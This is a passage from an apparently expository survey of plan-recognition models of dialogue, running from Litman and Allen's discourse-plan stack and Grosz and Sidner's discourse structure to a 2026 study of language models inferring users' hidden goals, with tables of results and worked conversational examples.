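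Such repairs are common. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which people initiated a repair about every 1.4 minutes on average.

A misunderstanding has to come to light before anyone can repair it. McRoy and Hirst (1995), in *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference*, modelled how this happens. Each reply displays how the speaker understood the previous remark. If the reply is one that people would normally expect, both assume that all is well. If it isn't, one of them may reconsider something said earlier. McRoy and Hirst work through this recorded exchange between a mother and her child, Russ:

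1. Mother asks, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" Russ thinks that he knows, but that she knows better. He takes her question as a *pretelling*, a way of announcing that she is about to tell him. (This is close to the offer that Perrault and Allen's program could not find in "Do you know the secret?") A pretelling conveys that the speaker knows the answer.
2. The expected response to a pretelling is to ask for the news, so Russ says "Who?" He might do so even if he didn't particularly want to know.
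3. Mother says, "I don't know." This contradicts what Russ thought she had conveyed in her first remark.
4. Russ looks for another act that she could have performed with the same words. The question could have been an indirect request for the names, which conveys that the speaker does *not* know them. This fits her latest remark.
5. Russ returns to the first question and gives the response that a request calls for: "Oh. Probably Mrs. McOwen and probably Mrs. Cadry and some of the teachers."

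This is a fourth-turn repair, because the person who misunderstood the first turn corrects the error in the fourth. Mother could have corrected it in the third turn by saying "No, I'm asking you." Hirst and colleagues point out that people are reluctant to correct one another, and that "I don't know" let her avoid making the correction.

The program can revisit earlier interpretations because it keeps a record of what each person has conveyed under each one. It prefers an interpretation that fits its expectations, and considers a misunderstanding only when it finds no coherent alternative.

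Expectations also limit how far the program has to search. Someone who says "I don't have a pencil" may want one to fill in a questionnaire, which they need to do to get a driver's license, which they need to drive to California. Pure plan inference has no obvious place to stop. McRoy and Hirst start from social conventions about which act follows which, such as an answer after a question, and infer further goals only when they need to.

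The program's success with this dialogue is a demonstration rather than a test, because the researchers chose which speech act it would consider when the words allowed several. The program also handles only mistakes about which speech act someone performed. It could not handle the misunderstanding with the teacher of CSC104, whose question the respondent recognized as a question. Hirst and colleagues acknowledged that most plan inference programs of the time could not detect or revise a wrongly inferred plan.

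Language models have had trouble with repair too. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models often settled on one interpretation of an ambiguous request, and GPT models often failed to use a user's correction properly.

### Can language models find a hidden goal?

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests language models on a problem that combines Pollack's concern with Carberry's. In its example, a bank customer tells a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the checking account, which triggers overdraft fees. This achieves the stated goal but not the two that the customer left out.

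The experiments used 500 artificial planning problems, 100 in each of five domains, such as stacking blocks. In each problem, a simulated human had two to six goals, and the robot's instructions left out at least one of them. The human also had two to four false beliefs about the starting situation, so the human's plan would not work. The language model received the true situation, the human's beliefs about it, the human's plan and the robot's incomplete goals, and had to list all the human's goals.

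The plan was the main clue to what the human wanted. If it included calibrating a camera, for example, the goal was probably to take a picture, even if the robot's instructions did not mention one.

In the first experiment, the prompt required Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B to give a final answer in a fixed format. None began with a question, but because of that requirement, this is weak evidence about how they would behave in a conversation.

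In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions. Another model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, knew the human's goals and answered in the human's place. The original models then tried again. Many runs with Llama and Mistral did not finish, so the main comparison is between Gemma and Qwen. The table gives the percentage of completed problems in which the model listed every goal and added no false ones, for two wordings of the prompt:

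| Model and domain | Wording 1, no questions | Wording 1, after questions | Wording 2, no questions | Wording 2, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Blocksworld | 13 | 42 | 11 | 47 |
| Gemma, Childsnack | 20 | 18 | 17 | 22 |
| Gemma, Driverlog | 31 | 32 | 16 | 30 |
| Gemma, Rovers | 22 | 21 | 13 | 25 |
| Gemma, Satellite | 4 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen, Blocksworld | 19 | 27 | 18 | 28 |
| Qwen, Childsnack | 24 | 13 | 20 | 11 |
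| Qwen, Driverlog | 39 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| Qwen, Rovers | 52 | 37 | 43 | 32 |
| Qwen, Satellite | 12 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

Asking questions helped Gemma a great deal in Blocksworld, where the share of hidden goals it found also rose from 28% to 69% with the second wording. But it made Qwen worse in Childsnack and Rovers with both wordings. One reason may be that asking led the models to add goals too readily. With the first wording, Qwen included at least one false goal in 11% of its answers before asking questions and 36% afterward. For Gemma, the figures were 17% and 33%.

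These are fairly small open models, so the scores don't show what the best assistants of 2026 can do. The researchers also chose the missing goals at random, so a model could not rely, as the station clerk did, on general knowledge of what people want.

The simulated human makes the effect of asking harder to judge. DeepSeek often just listed the goals, leaving the other model little to infer. At other times it gave false information, such as a claim that the robot's list of goals was already complete. Some of the wrong answers may therefore have come from bad information rather than bad questions.

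## How does a system follow clarifications, corrections and changes of topic?

In July 1976, M. K. Horrigan taped conversations at the information booth in Toronto's Union Station. In one, a passenger asks, "The eight-fifty to Montreal?" and the clerk replies, "Eight-fifty to Montreal. Gate seven." The passenger then asks, "Where is it?" The clerk says, "Down this way to the left. Second one on the left," and the passenger says, "OK. Thank you."

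Allen's program could have handled the opening question much as it handled "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" But "Where is it?" is harder to fit into a plan to board a train, which has three steps: buy a ticket, go to the gate at the departure time, and get on. Asking for the location of gate 7 isn't one of them. The passenger asks because the clerk's answer didn't tell her enough to get to the gate.

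Programs that followed longer conversations were mostly designed for topics that move through the steps of the task, so they had trouble with questions like this one. Yet such questions make up the whole conversation at an information booth, because people stop there when they don't know how to reach their train.

### Plans about plans

Allen, by then at the University of Rochester, and his student Diane Litman proposed in *A Plan Recognition Model for Clarification Subdialogues* (1984) that the passenger has more than one plan. They treated boarding the train as a domain plan and finding out the gate as a discourse plan, which is a plan about another plan. This developed a suggestion by Israel and Sidner that an utterance can be about the task plan without being a step in it.

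Their program keeps these plans on a stack, which works like a pile of plates. It can add a plan only at the top (a push) and remove one only from the top (a pop). The domain plan is at the bottom, and each discourse plan refers to the plan below it. (Grosz and Sidner's stack, by contrast, keeps track of what the speakers are attending to.)

Two operators describe how people get missing details:

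| Operator | Steps | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| SEEK-ID-PARAMETER(agent, parameter, plan) | Achieve KNOWREF(agent, parameter, plan) | The parameter belongs to the plan; ¬KNOWREF(agent, parameter, plan) |
| ASK(agent, term, plan) | REQUEST(agent, agent2, INFORMREF(agent2, agent, term, plan), plan), then INFORMREF(agent2, agent, term, plan) | ¬KNOWREF(agent, term, plan) |

A parameter is a value to be filled in in a plan, such as the train or the gate. An agent can do what SEEK-ID-PARAMETER requires by asking, since the effect of ASK is KNOWREF(agent, term, plan), or by reading the timetable.

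A constraint resembles a precondition, but the planner never tries to make it true. A traveller without enough money for a ticket can get some, but there is no point in trying to turn an information clerk into a ticket seller.

KNOWREF now takes a plan as its last argument and means that the agent knows enough about something to carry out that plan. For example, a passenger who has just heard "Gate seven" knows which gate it is, but may not know enough to walk there.

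### Fitting an utterance onto the stack

The program tries to interpret each utterance in four ways, in this order:

1. As a step that a plan on the stack already calls for, such as the answer to a question.
2. As part of a subplan of a plan on the stack.
3. As part of a new discourse plan about a plan on the stack.
4. As the start of something new, based on what people in that setting usually want.

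Along the way, the system applies heuristics based on Allen's earlier ones and discards any plan whose constraints can't be satisfied. In her doctoral dissertation, *Plan Recognition and Discourse Analysis*, Litman (1985) defends a similar order on the grounds that it adds as few new plans as possible. She had not tested this order against how people interpret conversations.

When the passenger says "The eight-fifty to Montreal?" the stack is empty, so only the last option is available:

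1. The parser supplies a surface request for some unspecified fact about a train that leaves at 8:50 and arrives in Montreal.
2. A request for information is a step in ASK, and ASK achieves the goal of SEEK-ID-PARAMETER.
3. SEEK-ID-PARAMETER requires the missing fact to be a parameter of some plan. Going to a train has two suitable parameters, a place and a time.
4. As with the 3:15 to Windsor, the passenger must be boarding the train and already knows the time, so she wants the gate. Here the program uses constraints to rule out the alternatives.

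Litman points out that a clerk at a ticket window would probably answer the same words with a price, because that clerk can sell tickets.

The stack then changes as follows:

| After this utterance | Bottom | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The eight-fifty to Montreal?" | Board the 8:50 | – | Find out the gate (asked) |
| "Gate seven." | Board the 8:50 | – | Find out the gate (answered) |
| "Where is it?" | Board the 8:50 | Find out the gate (answered) | Find out where gate 7 is (asked) |
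| "Second one on the left." | Board the 8:50 | Find out the gate (answered) | Find out where gate 7 is (answered) |
| "OK. Thank you." | Board the 8:50 | – | – |

After "Gate seven," the plan to find out the gate is complete, but it stays on the stack because the clerk can't yet tell whether the answer was good enough. "Where is it?" doesn't match any step of boarding, even through a subplan, so the program searches for a discourse plan about something on the stack. It finds a new SEEK-ID-PARAMETER plan about the old one. Litman and Allen relied on a separate component to work out that "it" meant gate 7, though Litman later noted that connecting the question to the stack would be enough to do this.

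The stack also helps the program predict what the passenger might say after hearing the directions. "Second what?" would be about the directions, "What's a gate?" about the clerk's first answer, and "It's from Toronto?" about the plan to board. To handle the last question, the program would pop both discourse plans before adding a new one. The passenger actually says "OK," which suggests that she has finished with the top plan, and "Thank you," which ends the conversation. Only the plan to board the train is left, and she can carry it out without talking to the clerk.

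### Correcting a plan under way

Litman later worked with five discourse plans:

| Discourse plan | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INTRODUCE-PLAN | Presents a plan by requesting one of its steps | "Show me the generic concept called 'employee.'" |
| CONTINUE-PLAN | Requests the next step | "OK, now make an individual employee concept …" |
| IDENTIFY-PARAMETER | Supplies a detail the hearer needs | "Gate seven." |
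| CORRECT-PLAN | Adds a step to a plan that would otherwise fail | "I can't fit a new ic below it." |
| MODIFY-PLAN | Starts a plan again with one detail changed | "How about tape2?" |

The last example comes from a typed exchange in which a computer operator refused to mount tape1. The user doesn't want to return to the original plan, so the program replaces it with a copy that uses a different tape.

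The examples about employees come from a scenario in which a user edits a diagram of concepts on a screen. The user asks to see the concept "employee," complains that a new individual concept (an "ic") won't fit below it, and adds "Can you move it up?" Litman's analysis runs as follows:

1. The user may want to add something to the diagram or only to look at it. Both plans begin with displaying the concept, so the program keeps a separate stack for each, and the system displays the concept.
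2. "I can't fit a new ic below it" makes sense only if the user is adding something, so the program drops the other stack. It recognizes a CORRECT-PLAN, in which some unknown step must come between displaying the concept and fitting in the new one.
3. "Can you move it up?" supplies the unknown step. The program places it on the stack as an IDENTIFY-PARAMETER about the correction.
4. The system pops both discourse plans and moves the concept. "OK, now make …" then continues the original plan.

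The user had to make this correction because the system displayed the concept before it had inferred that the user wanted to add something. With that information, it could have left room.

### "By the way" and "anyway"

Speakers often signal how a remark relates to the conversation so far. Litman gave the program a list of such phrases, which she called clue words, and the discourse plans they suggest:

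| Phrase | What it suggests | Likely change to the stack |
|---|---|---|
| "By the way," "incidentally" | A new plan, a clarification or a correction | Push |
| "Now," "also" | The next step of the current plan | Push only the request to continue |
| "Anyway" | A return to an interrupted plan | Pop, then continue |
| "OK" | The next step, perhaps of an interrupted plan | Continue, perhaps after a pop |
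| "How about" | A new plan or a modified one | Push or replace |
| "No" | A correction or a modification | Push or replace |

These phrases change the order in which the program tries its options. After "by the way," for example, it doesn't try to interpret the remark as the next step of the current plan.

In another of Litman's dialogues, an adviser guides a novice through a Chinese recipe by computer terminal. The adviser says "by the way" before suggesting rice, and the novice replies that there isn't any. The adviser then asks "Are you going to use the wok?" without signalling a return to the main dish. To follow this, the program must try and fail to connect the wok with the rice before it returns to the recipe.

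Sidner and Grosz had claimed that hearers can't understand many interruptions unless the speaker marks them. On Litman's account, an unmarked interruption, such as the correction "I can't fit a new ic below it", only takes more searching. The program would, however, misinterpret a remark that continued the current topic if the speaker began with "by the way", because it would favor reading the remark as an interruption.

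### When several readings survive

If more than one interpretation remains possible, the program stops searching and keeps a stack for each. If the speaker may have more to say, the program can wait, since the next remark often resolves the ambiguity. If it is the hearer's turn, the hearer should ask a clarifying question. This rule doesn't account for whether the answer would be worth the interruption.

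The clerk at Union Station sometimes had to ask what people wanted. One person said only "Track eleven?" The clerk asked whether the person worked there, and then "What do you want to go to track eleven for?" The person was looking for an employment office, which was behind gate nine. Directions to track eleven would have answered the question but sent the person to the wrong place. Litman's program could not have had this conversation because it did not produce replies.

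### Conversations that don't fit a stack

People sometimes leave a topic without finishing it. When a user of the diagram editor asked whether there was a role called "retirement fund," the system said no and asked what the user was trying to add. The user ignored the question and suggested another name. The program first looks for an interpretation that keeps the unanswered question, and if it finds none, it can remove the question.

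A more serious problem arises when two topics remain open at once. In the cooking dialogue, the novice has ginger powder instead of fresh ginger. The two speakers switch several times between arguing about whether the powder is an acceptable substitute and discussing how to peel and slice the eggplant. A program with a stack would have to treat each topic as finished whenever the speakers left it and start it again whenever they came back. Litman conceded that this does not capture how both topics stay active, but she found such conversations uncommon in her data.

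Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, reported that most plan recognition systems for dialogue still could not follow users who jumped between plans, and that most had no specific strategy for recovering from a wrong inference.

Litman implemented only part of her theory. By 1985, the program could build the stack for "The eight-fifty to Montreal?" from a hand-supplied analysis of the sentence. A parser for the train questions existed but was not connected to it. She traced the rest of the dialogues by hand, so they show that the theory can account for these conversations but don't measure how often a program would understand new ones. The theory also assumed that user and system knew the same plans, so it does not cover the mistaken users Pollack studied.

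### Separating problem-solving from communication

Litman and Allen published a fuller version of their theory in 1987. Lambert and Carberry, in *A Tripartite Plan-Based Model of Dialogue* (1991), objected that its discourse plans mix two kinds of action. CORRECT-PLAN mainly involves problem-solving (working out what to do), whereas IDENTIFY-PARAMETER mainly involves conveying information.

They considered another limitation more important. Suppose an adviser tells a client that the city of xxx "is considering filing for bankruptcy," and then adds "One of your mutual funds owns xxx bonds." Together the remarks are a warning, though neither is one by itself. Litman and Allen's program can't recognize the warning because it has to find a plan for the first remark before it processes the second. It could link "I can't fit a new ic below it" with "Can you move it up?" only because it could identify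 the first sentence as a correction before processing the second.

Lambert and Carberry therefore used three levels, each with its own tree of actions:

| Level | Example | Who acts | How long the system remembers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Getting a minor in mathematics | The person who will carry out the plan | Throughout the conversation |
| Problem-solving | Building a plan for getting the minor | Both people together | Mostly until the action is complete |
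| Discourse | Asking what to do | Whoever is speaking | Mostly until the action is complete |

Actions at one level enable actions at the next. People ask questions to build a plan, and build the plan to carry it out later. The system keeps the domain plan because it will need the plan to give good advice and the speakers may return to a part they have already discussed.

In their main example, a student says "I want a math minor. What should I do?" The first sentence informs the adviser of a goal, but a speaker could do that for many reasons, so the system leaves the sentence's role at the discourse level open. It can still infer that the student wants help building a plan, since the adviser has to know the goal before they can build one together.

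After the second sentence, the system first checks whether the student is still trying to get the adviser to understand or believe the first one. When this check fails, it looks for a larger discourse action that could include both sentences. It finds that asking for information can include giving the background that makes a question reasonable. The system classifies "I want a math minor" as background to a question only after this step.

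The discourse level also tracks whether people accept what they hear. A student who learns that Dr. Baker is teaching a course and then asks "What time does it meet?" has implicitly accepted the answer. But if the student hears that a course meets from seven to nine in the evening and replies "CS400 meets at night?", the question expresses surprise, and the student has not yet accepted the answer.

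Lambert and Carberry presented the model through worked examples and reported no implementation or test. They were still studying how to recognize warnings, so even the bankruptcy example was still a goal for the model.

Lance Ramshaw proposed a different set of three levels at about the same time. Lambert and Carberry describe his middle level as a place for exploring plans that the speaker has not yet adopted. A customer who asks what kinds of savings account a bank offers is exploring, but one who asks "To whom do I make out the check?" has already decided to open an account, so Ramshaw's model connects that question directly to carrying out the plan. Lambert and Carberry's model treats both questions as part of building a plan.

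The difference matters because an adviser might mention alternatives to the customer who is exploring but needn't offer them to the one writing a check. Lambert and Carberry acknowledged that they had not yet dealt with this difference but thought they could add it to their problem-solving level. They also found two weaknesses in Ramshaw's approach. It assumes that the overall goal is known from the start, and it doesn't seem to allow for conditional decisions, such as a student deciding to take French if she chooses a Bachelor of Arts degree.

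### Clarifying what a phrase refers to

People may need to clarify the plan behind a single phrase. In experiments by Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, people had to identify abstract figures from each other's descriptions. One person described a figure as a man reading, holding his book to the left. The other replied "Okay, kind of standing up?" and the first said "Yeah," so both contributed to the final description.

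Heeman and Hirst (1995), in *Collaborating on Referring Expressions*, used discourse plans to model such exchanges. This is the program from Hirst's group that treats a description as a plan. Each part of the description is a step. The noun in "the black bird," for instance, limits the candidates to birds, and "black" limits them further. The last step requires exactly one candidate to remain. The hearer's response depends on whether the plan fails, and where:

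| Objects that fit | Where the plan fails | Hearer's judgment | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At a particular part of the description | Reject | Replace that part |
| One | Nowhere | Accept | None needed |
| Several | At the last step | Postpone | Add a detail or replace something |

A hearer who rejects a description can indicate which part caused the problem. Someone who sees nothing odd might respond to "the weird creature" with "What weird thing?" If several objects fit, no single word is wrong, and the description needs more detail. A hearer who asks "Kind of standing up?" postpones judgment and suggests a detail.

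The two people can agree to work with a repaired description before they know whether it will succeed. This lets the program represent a conversation in which both people are still unsure, whereas an ordinary planner would reject any plan not predicted to work.

Unlike Litman's program, Heeman and Hirst's program could construct utterances as well as interpret them. Its input and output were formal representations of speech acts rather than English sentences. It dealt with descriptions in isolation and only with objects that both people already knew about. If the hearer had to repair a description that fitted several objects, the program selected one of the objects arbitrarily.

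## How are the purposes of a longer conversation organized?

A plan to board a train explains why a passenger asks where gate 7 is. But people also argue, explain things and tell stories, often without such a task. Grosz and Sidner set out a theory meant to cover these cases too in *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (1986). They kept the idea that people talk to achieve something, but allowed any kind of aim. A speaker might want Ruth to fix a flat tire, to believe that the campfire has started, or to accept the smell of smoke as evidence that it has.

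The theory has three parts, which earlier accounts often failed to distinguish. The linguistic structure is the division of a conversation into segments, some nested inside others. The intentional structure consists of the purposes behind the segments and how those purposes relate to each other. The attentional state is a record of the objects, properties and purposes in focus at each moment.

### Purposes that the hearer has to recognize

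A discourse segment purpose is the intention behind one segment of a conversation, and the speaker means the hearer to recognize that intention. The conversation as a whole has a purpose of the same kind. Grosz and Sidner assumed that each segment has only one purpose, though they expected this assumption to prove too strong.

This extends Grice's requirement from single utterances to whole segments. A segment's purpose, like a compliment, has its effect only if the hearer recognizes it. Other motives can stay private, so a hearer doesn't need to infer everything a speaker wants. For example, someone who tells a story to impress his friends would probably prefer them not to notice. The wish to impress may be his main reason for speaking, but it is not a segment purpose, and his friends can follow the story without recognizing it.

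Two relations connect the purposes:

- One purpose *dominates* another if the speaker means the second to help achieve the first.
- One purpose *satisfaction-precedes* another if the first has to be achieved before the second.

Grosz and Sidner argued that a theory of conversation can't depend on a fixed list of purposes, because no list covers all the purposes people can have. The theory can use these two relations whatever the purposes are.

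They also linked dominance to facts about the task. Suppose S wants H to do A, and also to do a₁, a₂ and so on. Then, for each aᵢ:

Believe(S, Generates(A, a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₙ)) ⇔ DOM(Intend(S, Intend(H, Do(A))), Intend(S, Intend(H, Do(aᵢ))))

The wish that H do A dominates the wish that H do aᵢ exactly when S believes that the smaller acts are a way of doing A. "Generates" has a looser meaning here than in Pollack's work, because the acts S mentions may be only some of those needed to do A.

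A parallel rule covers arguments, with evidence supporting a conclusion instead of acts generating another act. The one difference is that a reader has to accept that the evidence supports the conclusion, since the writer wants her to believe the conclusion because of that evidence. Someone following instructions needs no opinion about why they work, as long as she can tell that the instructor thinks they do.

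### Taking off a flywheel

Grosz and Sidner's main example of a task is a recorded conversation in which an expert helps an apprentice take a machine apart. The apprentice has to remove a flywheel, which two setscrews hold to a shaft. The conversation has five main segments:

| Segment | What happens | Purpose | Contributes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The expert says to loosen the screws and pull the wheel off | Expert wants the apprentice to remove the flywheel | – |
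| 2 | The apprentice can find only one screw, then realizes she was looking at the wrong wheel | Apprentice wants to be told where the other screw is | 1 |
| 3 | The apprentice finds her tool awkward, then discovers an angle that works | Apprentice wants the expert to identify another tool | 1 |
| 4 | The screws are loose, but the wheel won't come off | Apprentice wants to be told how to get it off | 1 |
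| 5 | The expert explains how to use a wheelpuller | Expert wants the apprentice to know how to use it | 4 |

Purpose 2 satisfaction-precedes purpose 3, and both satisfaction-precede purpose 4. Neither person states this whole order. The expert says that the screws come before the wheel, but the apprentice has to know for herself that she must find a screw before she can turn it.

These purposes differ from a plan for removing a flywheel. An ordinary plan has no step for looking at the wrong wheel, and the conversation leaves out necessary acts that need no discussion, such as picking up the wrench.

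To model attention, Grosz and Sidner gave each segment a focus space, which holds the segment's purpose and the things that are in focus during it. The spaces form a stack. If a new purpose contributes to the current one, its space goes on top. If it contributes to an earlier purpose, the hearer first removes the spaces above that one. During the flywheel conversation, the stack holds these objects:

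| Topic | Bottom | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing screw | Flywheel, setscrews | – | First screw, second screw |
| The awkward tool | Flywheel, setscrews | – | Allen wrench, keys |
| The wheelpuller | Flywheel, setscrews | Flywheel, setscrews | Wheelpuller |

The flywheel and setscrews appear twice in the last row because the apprentice mentions them again when she asks for help getting the wheel off.

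While the wheelpuller's focus space is on top of the stack, the expert says, "Loosen the screw in the center." The two people have spent most of the conversation on the setscrews, but the expert means the large screw in the middle of the wheelpuller, which also has two small screws at the sides. The hearer searches the top space first and finds the large screw there, so she never has to consider the setscrews.

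The focus stack records only attention, unlike Litman's stack of plans, so it is empty when the conversation ends. The intentional structure is complete by then.

### Pronouns, cue phrases and interruptions

In another conversation about machinery, an apprentice mentions a stuck bolt. The expert asks to see one wrench and then another, and the apprentice replies, "I already got it loosened." "It" must refer to the bolt, even though a wrench was mentioned last. The hearer can tell because people loosen bolts, not wrenches, and because the segment about the bolt is still open.

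A speaker can mark such a return with "anyway" or another phrase that Litman used to choose among plans. Grosz and Sidner called these cue phrases and distinguished the information they give about purposes from the information they give about attention. A speaker can use "for example" to show that a new purpose contributes to the current one. "Now" signals only a change of attention, and the hearer has to work out whether the speaker is starting something new or going back.

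The theory distinguishes three kinds of interruption:

| Kind | Typical opening | Relation to the interrupted purpose | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| True interruption | "Excuse me a minute" | None | Objects from the interrupted segment become unavailable |
| Digression | "Speaking of John …" | None | At least one object carries over |
| Flashback | "Oops, I forgot …" | Must be satisfied first | Uncertain |

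In one example of a true interruption, someone says that John came by and left the groceries, tells some children to stop what they are doing, and continues "and I put them away after he left." The speaker has finished with the children, so "them" means the groceries. While scolding the children, however, the speaker would have had to point at the groceries to refer to them in "put them away."

In the example of a flashback, a user entering facts about companies and their staff into a computer starts to enter Bill, then remembers that he hasn't entered Bill's employer, ABC. He deals with ABC and says "Now back to Bill." Grosz and Sidner considered three ways to model attention during a flashback, including moving the interrupted spaces to a second stack, but didn't have the evidence to choose among them. They did not count clarifications like "Where is it?" as interruptions, because these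 share a purpose with the segment before them.

The theory also explains why returning to yesterday's topic differs from returning after an interruption. Two friends who discussed Jack's bad behavior yesterday can take the subject up again today, but one of them can't begin with "Remember our discussion about him at the party?" The focus space from yesterday's conversation is gone, even though its purpose remains, so the speaker has to name Jack again.

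An ordinary stack has no barrier like the one that hides the groceries during the scolding. Grosz and Sidner conceded in a note that the stack was probably not quite the right structure and that they didn't know what should replace it.

### Do people find the same segments?

If segments are real, different people should divide the same conversation in roughly the same places. When Grosz and Sidner wrote, the evidence for this was mostly informal. Several studies in the 1990s tested the prediction, though mainly on monologues.

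In *Intonational Features of Local and Global Discourse Structure*, Hirschberg and Grosz had seven people divide up news stories read aloud by a professional newscaster, following instructions based on the theory. Four worked from the text alone, and three also listened to the recording. For the one story the paper reports, no two divisions were identical, but six of the seven people did not differ significantly over where segments began. This alone is weak evidence of agreement, since people may differ without the test detecting it. Passonneau and Litman, in *Discourse Segmentation by Human and Automated Means*, report that agreement across all three stories in the study ranged from 74% to 95%.

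Some disagreements were about whether a short remark deserved its own segment. In others, everyone noticed a break, but some people thought it started a new segment while others thought the story returned to an old one. The second kind matters more for the theory because the two readings leave different things in focus.

Passonneau and Litman used transcripts of twenty people telling someone else about a film in which a man picks pears. Seven people with no training divided each transcript wherever they thought the speaker's intention changed. On average, they agreed with the majority at 89% of the possible places. But a majority marked a boundary at only about 12% of those places, so someone who never marked one would have agreed with the majority about 88% of the time. Where a majority did mark a boundary, individuals agreed 73% of the time.

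At least six of the seven people chose the same boundary about 4.5 times in every hundred phrases, which would be extremely unlikely if they had placed their boundaries at random. In one transcript, the boundaries that at least five people chose nearly matched the seven episodes of the film. So people recognize some of the same major breaks. But a film with clear episodes is probably easier to divide than most conversations, and the researchers did not ask people which segments lay inside others.

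In *A Prosodic Analysis of Discourse Segments in Direction-Giving Monologues*, Hirschberg and Nakatani measured how well people agree on the way a discourse divides into segments. One man gave directions around Boston and later read a transcript of them aloud. Three people who knew the theory well marked the segments from the text alone, and another three also heard the recording. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The figures for nesting come from a lenient measure.

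| What people had | Where segments begin (read aloud) | Where segments begin (spontaneous) | Nesting (read aloud) | Nesting (spontaneous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Text and recording | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Hearing the speaker's voice helped a lot. The speaker tended to begin a segment at a higher pitch and after a longer pause. Agreement was lower about how segments nest, although the stack depends on this nesting.

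Dialogue may be harder to divide. Passonneau and Litman describe a study by Flammia and Zue in which five people divided 18 telephone dialogues by topic. Their average agreement was only 0.45 on the same kind of scale, though they had minimal instructions and varied in experience.

### A stack or a limited memory?

A stack treats a long interruption the same way as a short one. In *Limited Attention and Discourse Structure*, Walker thought this was a mistake because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. In one of her examples, a caller to a radio show about money says that his daughter is working. The host asks his name, which is Hank, and tells him to go ahead. Hank continues, "as well as her uh husband," and is easy to understand. Walker then lengthened the interruption by having the host check the spelling of "Hank." In her judgment, this makes the same words difficult or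 even impossible to interpret, although the stack is the same in both versions.

Walker proposed replacing the stack with a cache, a small store of information that people can use almost instantly. Earlier research suggested that it might hold two or three sentences, or about seven propositions. New information pushes older information into long-term memory unless the person makes an effort to keep it in the cache. Retrieving information from long-term memory also takes effort. Walker kept Grosz and Sidner's hierarchy of purposes and changed only their account of attention.

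The cache can also explain why people repeat things that both of them know. In another call, Harry advises a woman to spread her money around instead of keeping it all in six-month certificates. After they discuss retirement investments, he returns to the certificates and repeats that they all run for six months and that he would like to see them spread out. On Walker's account, the reminder brings these points back into the cache, where the caller can connect them with his next remark, about not putting all your eggs in one basket. The reminder would seem unnecessary if the points were already back on top of the stack.

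Remarks like "I already got it loosened" seem to favor the stack, so Walker examined all 21 natural examples she could find in the literature. In ten, nothing else under discussion matched the pronoun in gender and number. In seven more, the verb or what the speakers had already said ruled out the alternatives. In another two, repeated information made clear what the pronoun referred to, and in the last two, the competing person or thing had never been prominent. She concluded that a hearer could use these clues to find the right object in long-term memory without a stack.

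Grosz and Gordon, in *Conceptions of Limited Attention and Discourse Focus*, replied that "as well as her uh husband" is only a fragment, so a hearer has to remember the exact words before the interruption to understand it. The stack was never a model of that kind of memory. They thought that "OK, well, her husband also works" would be much easier to understand after either interruption. Walker herself had suggested that losing the exact words could explain the difficulty.

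Their other explanation for Harry's reminder was that it may tell the caller which purpose he is returning to, namely his advice about spreading the money and not just the certificates in general. They also objected that Walker had not specified what people keep in the cache or how they search long-term memory. In one of her 21 examples, the verb is supposed to identify the machine that someone wants to make work, but the room was full of equipment the verb could apply to. And if two extra lines are enough to empty the cache, speakers might have to keep repeating themselves within any long segment.

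As part of this defense, Grosz and Gordon held that pronouns depend on a more local kind of attention, and that the stack alone can't explain how people interpret them after an interruption. This weakens the original case for a hierarchy, which rested partly on such pronouns. Neither side had run the experiments that would decide the matter, such as measuring how long people take to understand a pronoun after interruptions of different lengths.

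### Working out the purpose

Grosz and Sidner described how purposes fit together but did not give a procedure for inferring them. They identified three sources of evidence: cue phrases, the intentions behind single utterances, and knowledge of the subject. It is much less clear how a hearer should combine these. For example, someone might ask an assistant to arrange a two-week trip to Palo Alto and add "I fly only on TWA," which restricts the flights the assistant can book. If the speaker then says that the rates go up tomorrow, the trip stays the same but the assistant should call today. Both remarks are statements that follow a request, so their form doesn't reveal what they contribute.

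A purpose can also become clear very late. Grosz and Sidner analyzed a 1917 essay whose overall purpose is to convince readers that parents and teachers should protect the young from too many movies. The author states this directly only in the last sentence. Readers must organize the earlier segments before they reach that sentence, and Grosz and Sidner conjectured that they start with a vaguer version of the purpose and refine it.

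Moore and Pollack, in *A Problem for RST*, showed that inference may have to run in two directions. They criticized rhetorical structure theory, in which William Mann and Sandra Thompson connected neighboring parts of a text by relations such as "cause" and "evidence." An analyst using that theory normally chooses one relation for each pair of parts. Moore and Pollack argued that each pair always needs both an informational relation, between the facts the speaker describes, and an intentional relation, between the things the speaker is trying to achieve.

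Their example is "George Bush supports big business. He's sure to veto House Bill 1711." A hearer who knows that the bill puts strict environmental controls on manufacturers can see that Bush's support for big business might cause him to veto it, and then infer that the speaker is offering that support as evidence. A hearer who knows nothing about the bill, but expects the speaker to argue that Bush will veto it, can reason in the opposite direction. She infers that the first sentence is evidence, and therefore that the bill must be bad for big business.

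The two kinds of relation can also form different structures. Suppose a woman asks her husband to come home by five so that they can go to the hardware store and finish some bookshelves. As far as the facts go, coming home makes the trip possible, and the trip makes it possible to finish the shelves. But she is planning a surprise party for him, and she mentions the store and the shelves only to get him home. If he replies that he has already borrowed a saw, she still needs him home, so she has to give another reason, such as a storm on the way.

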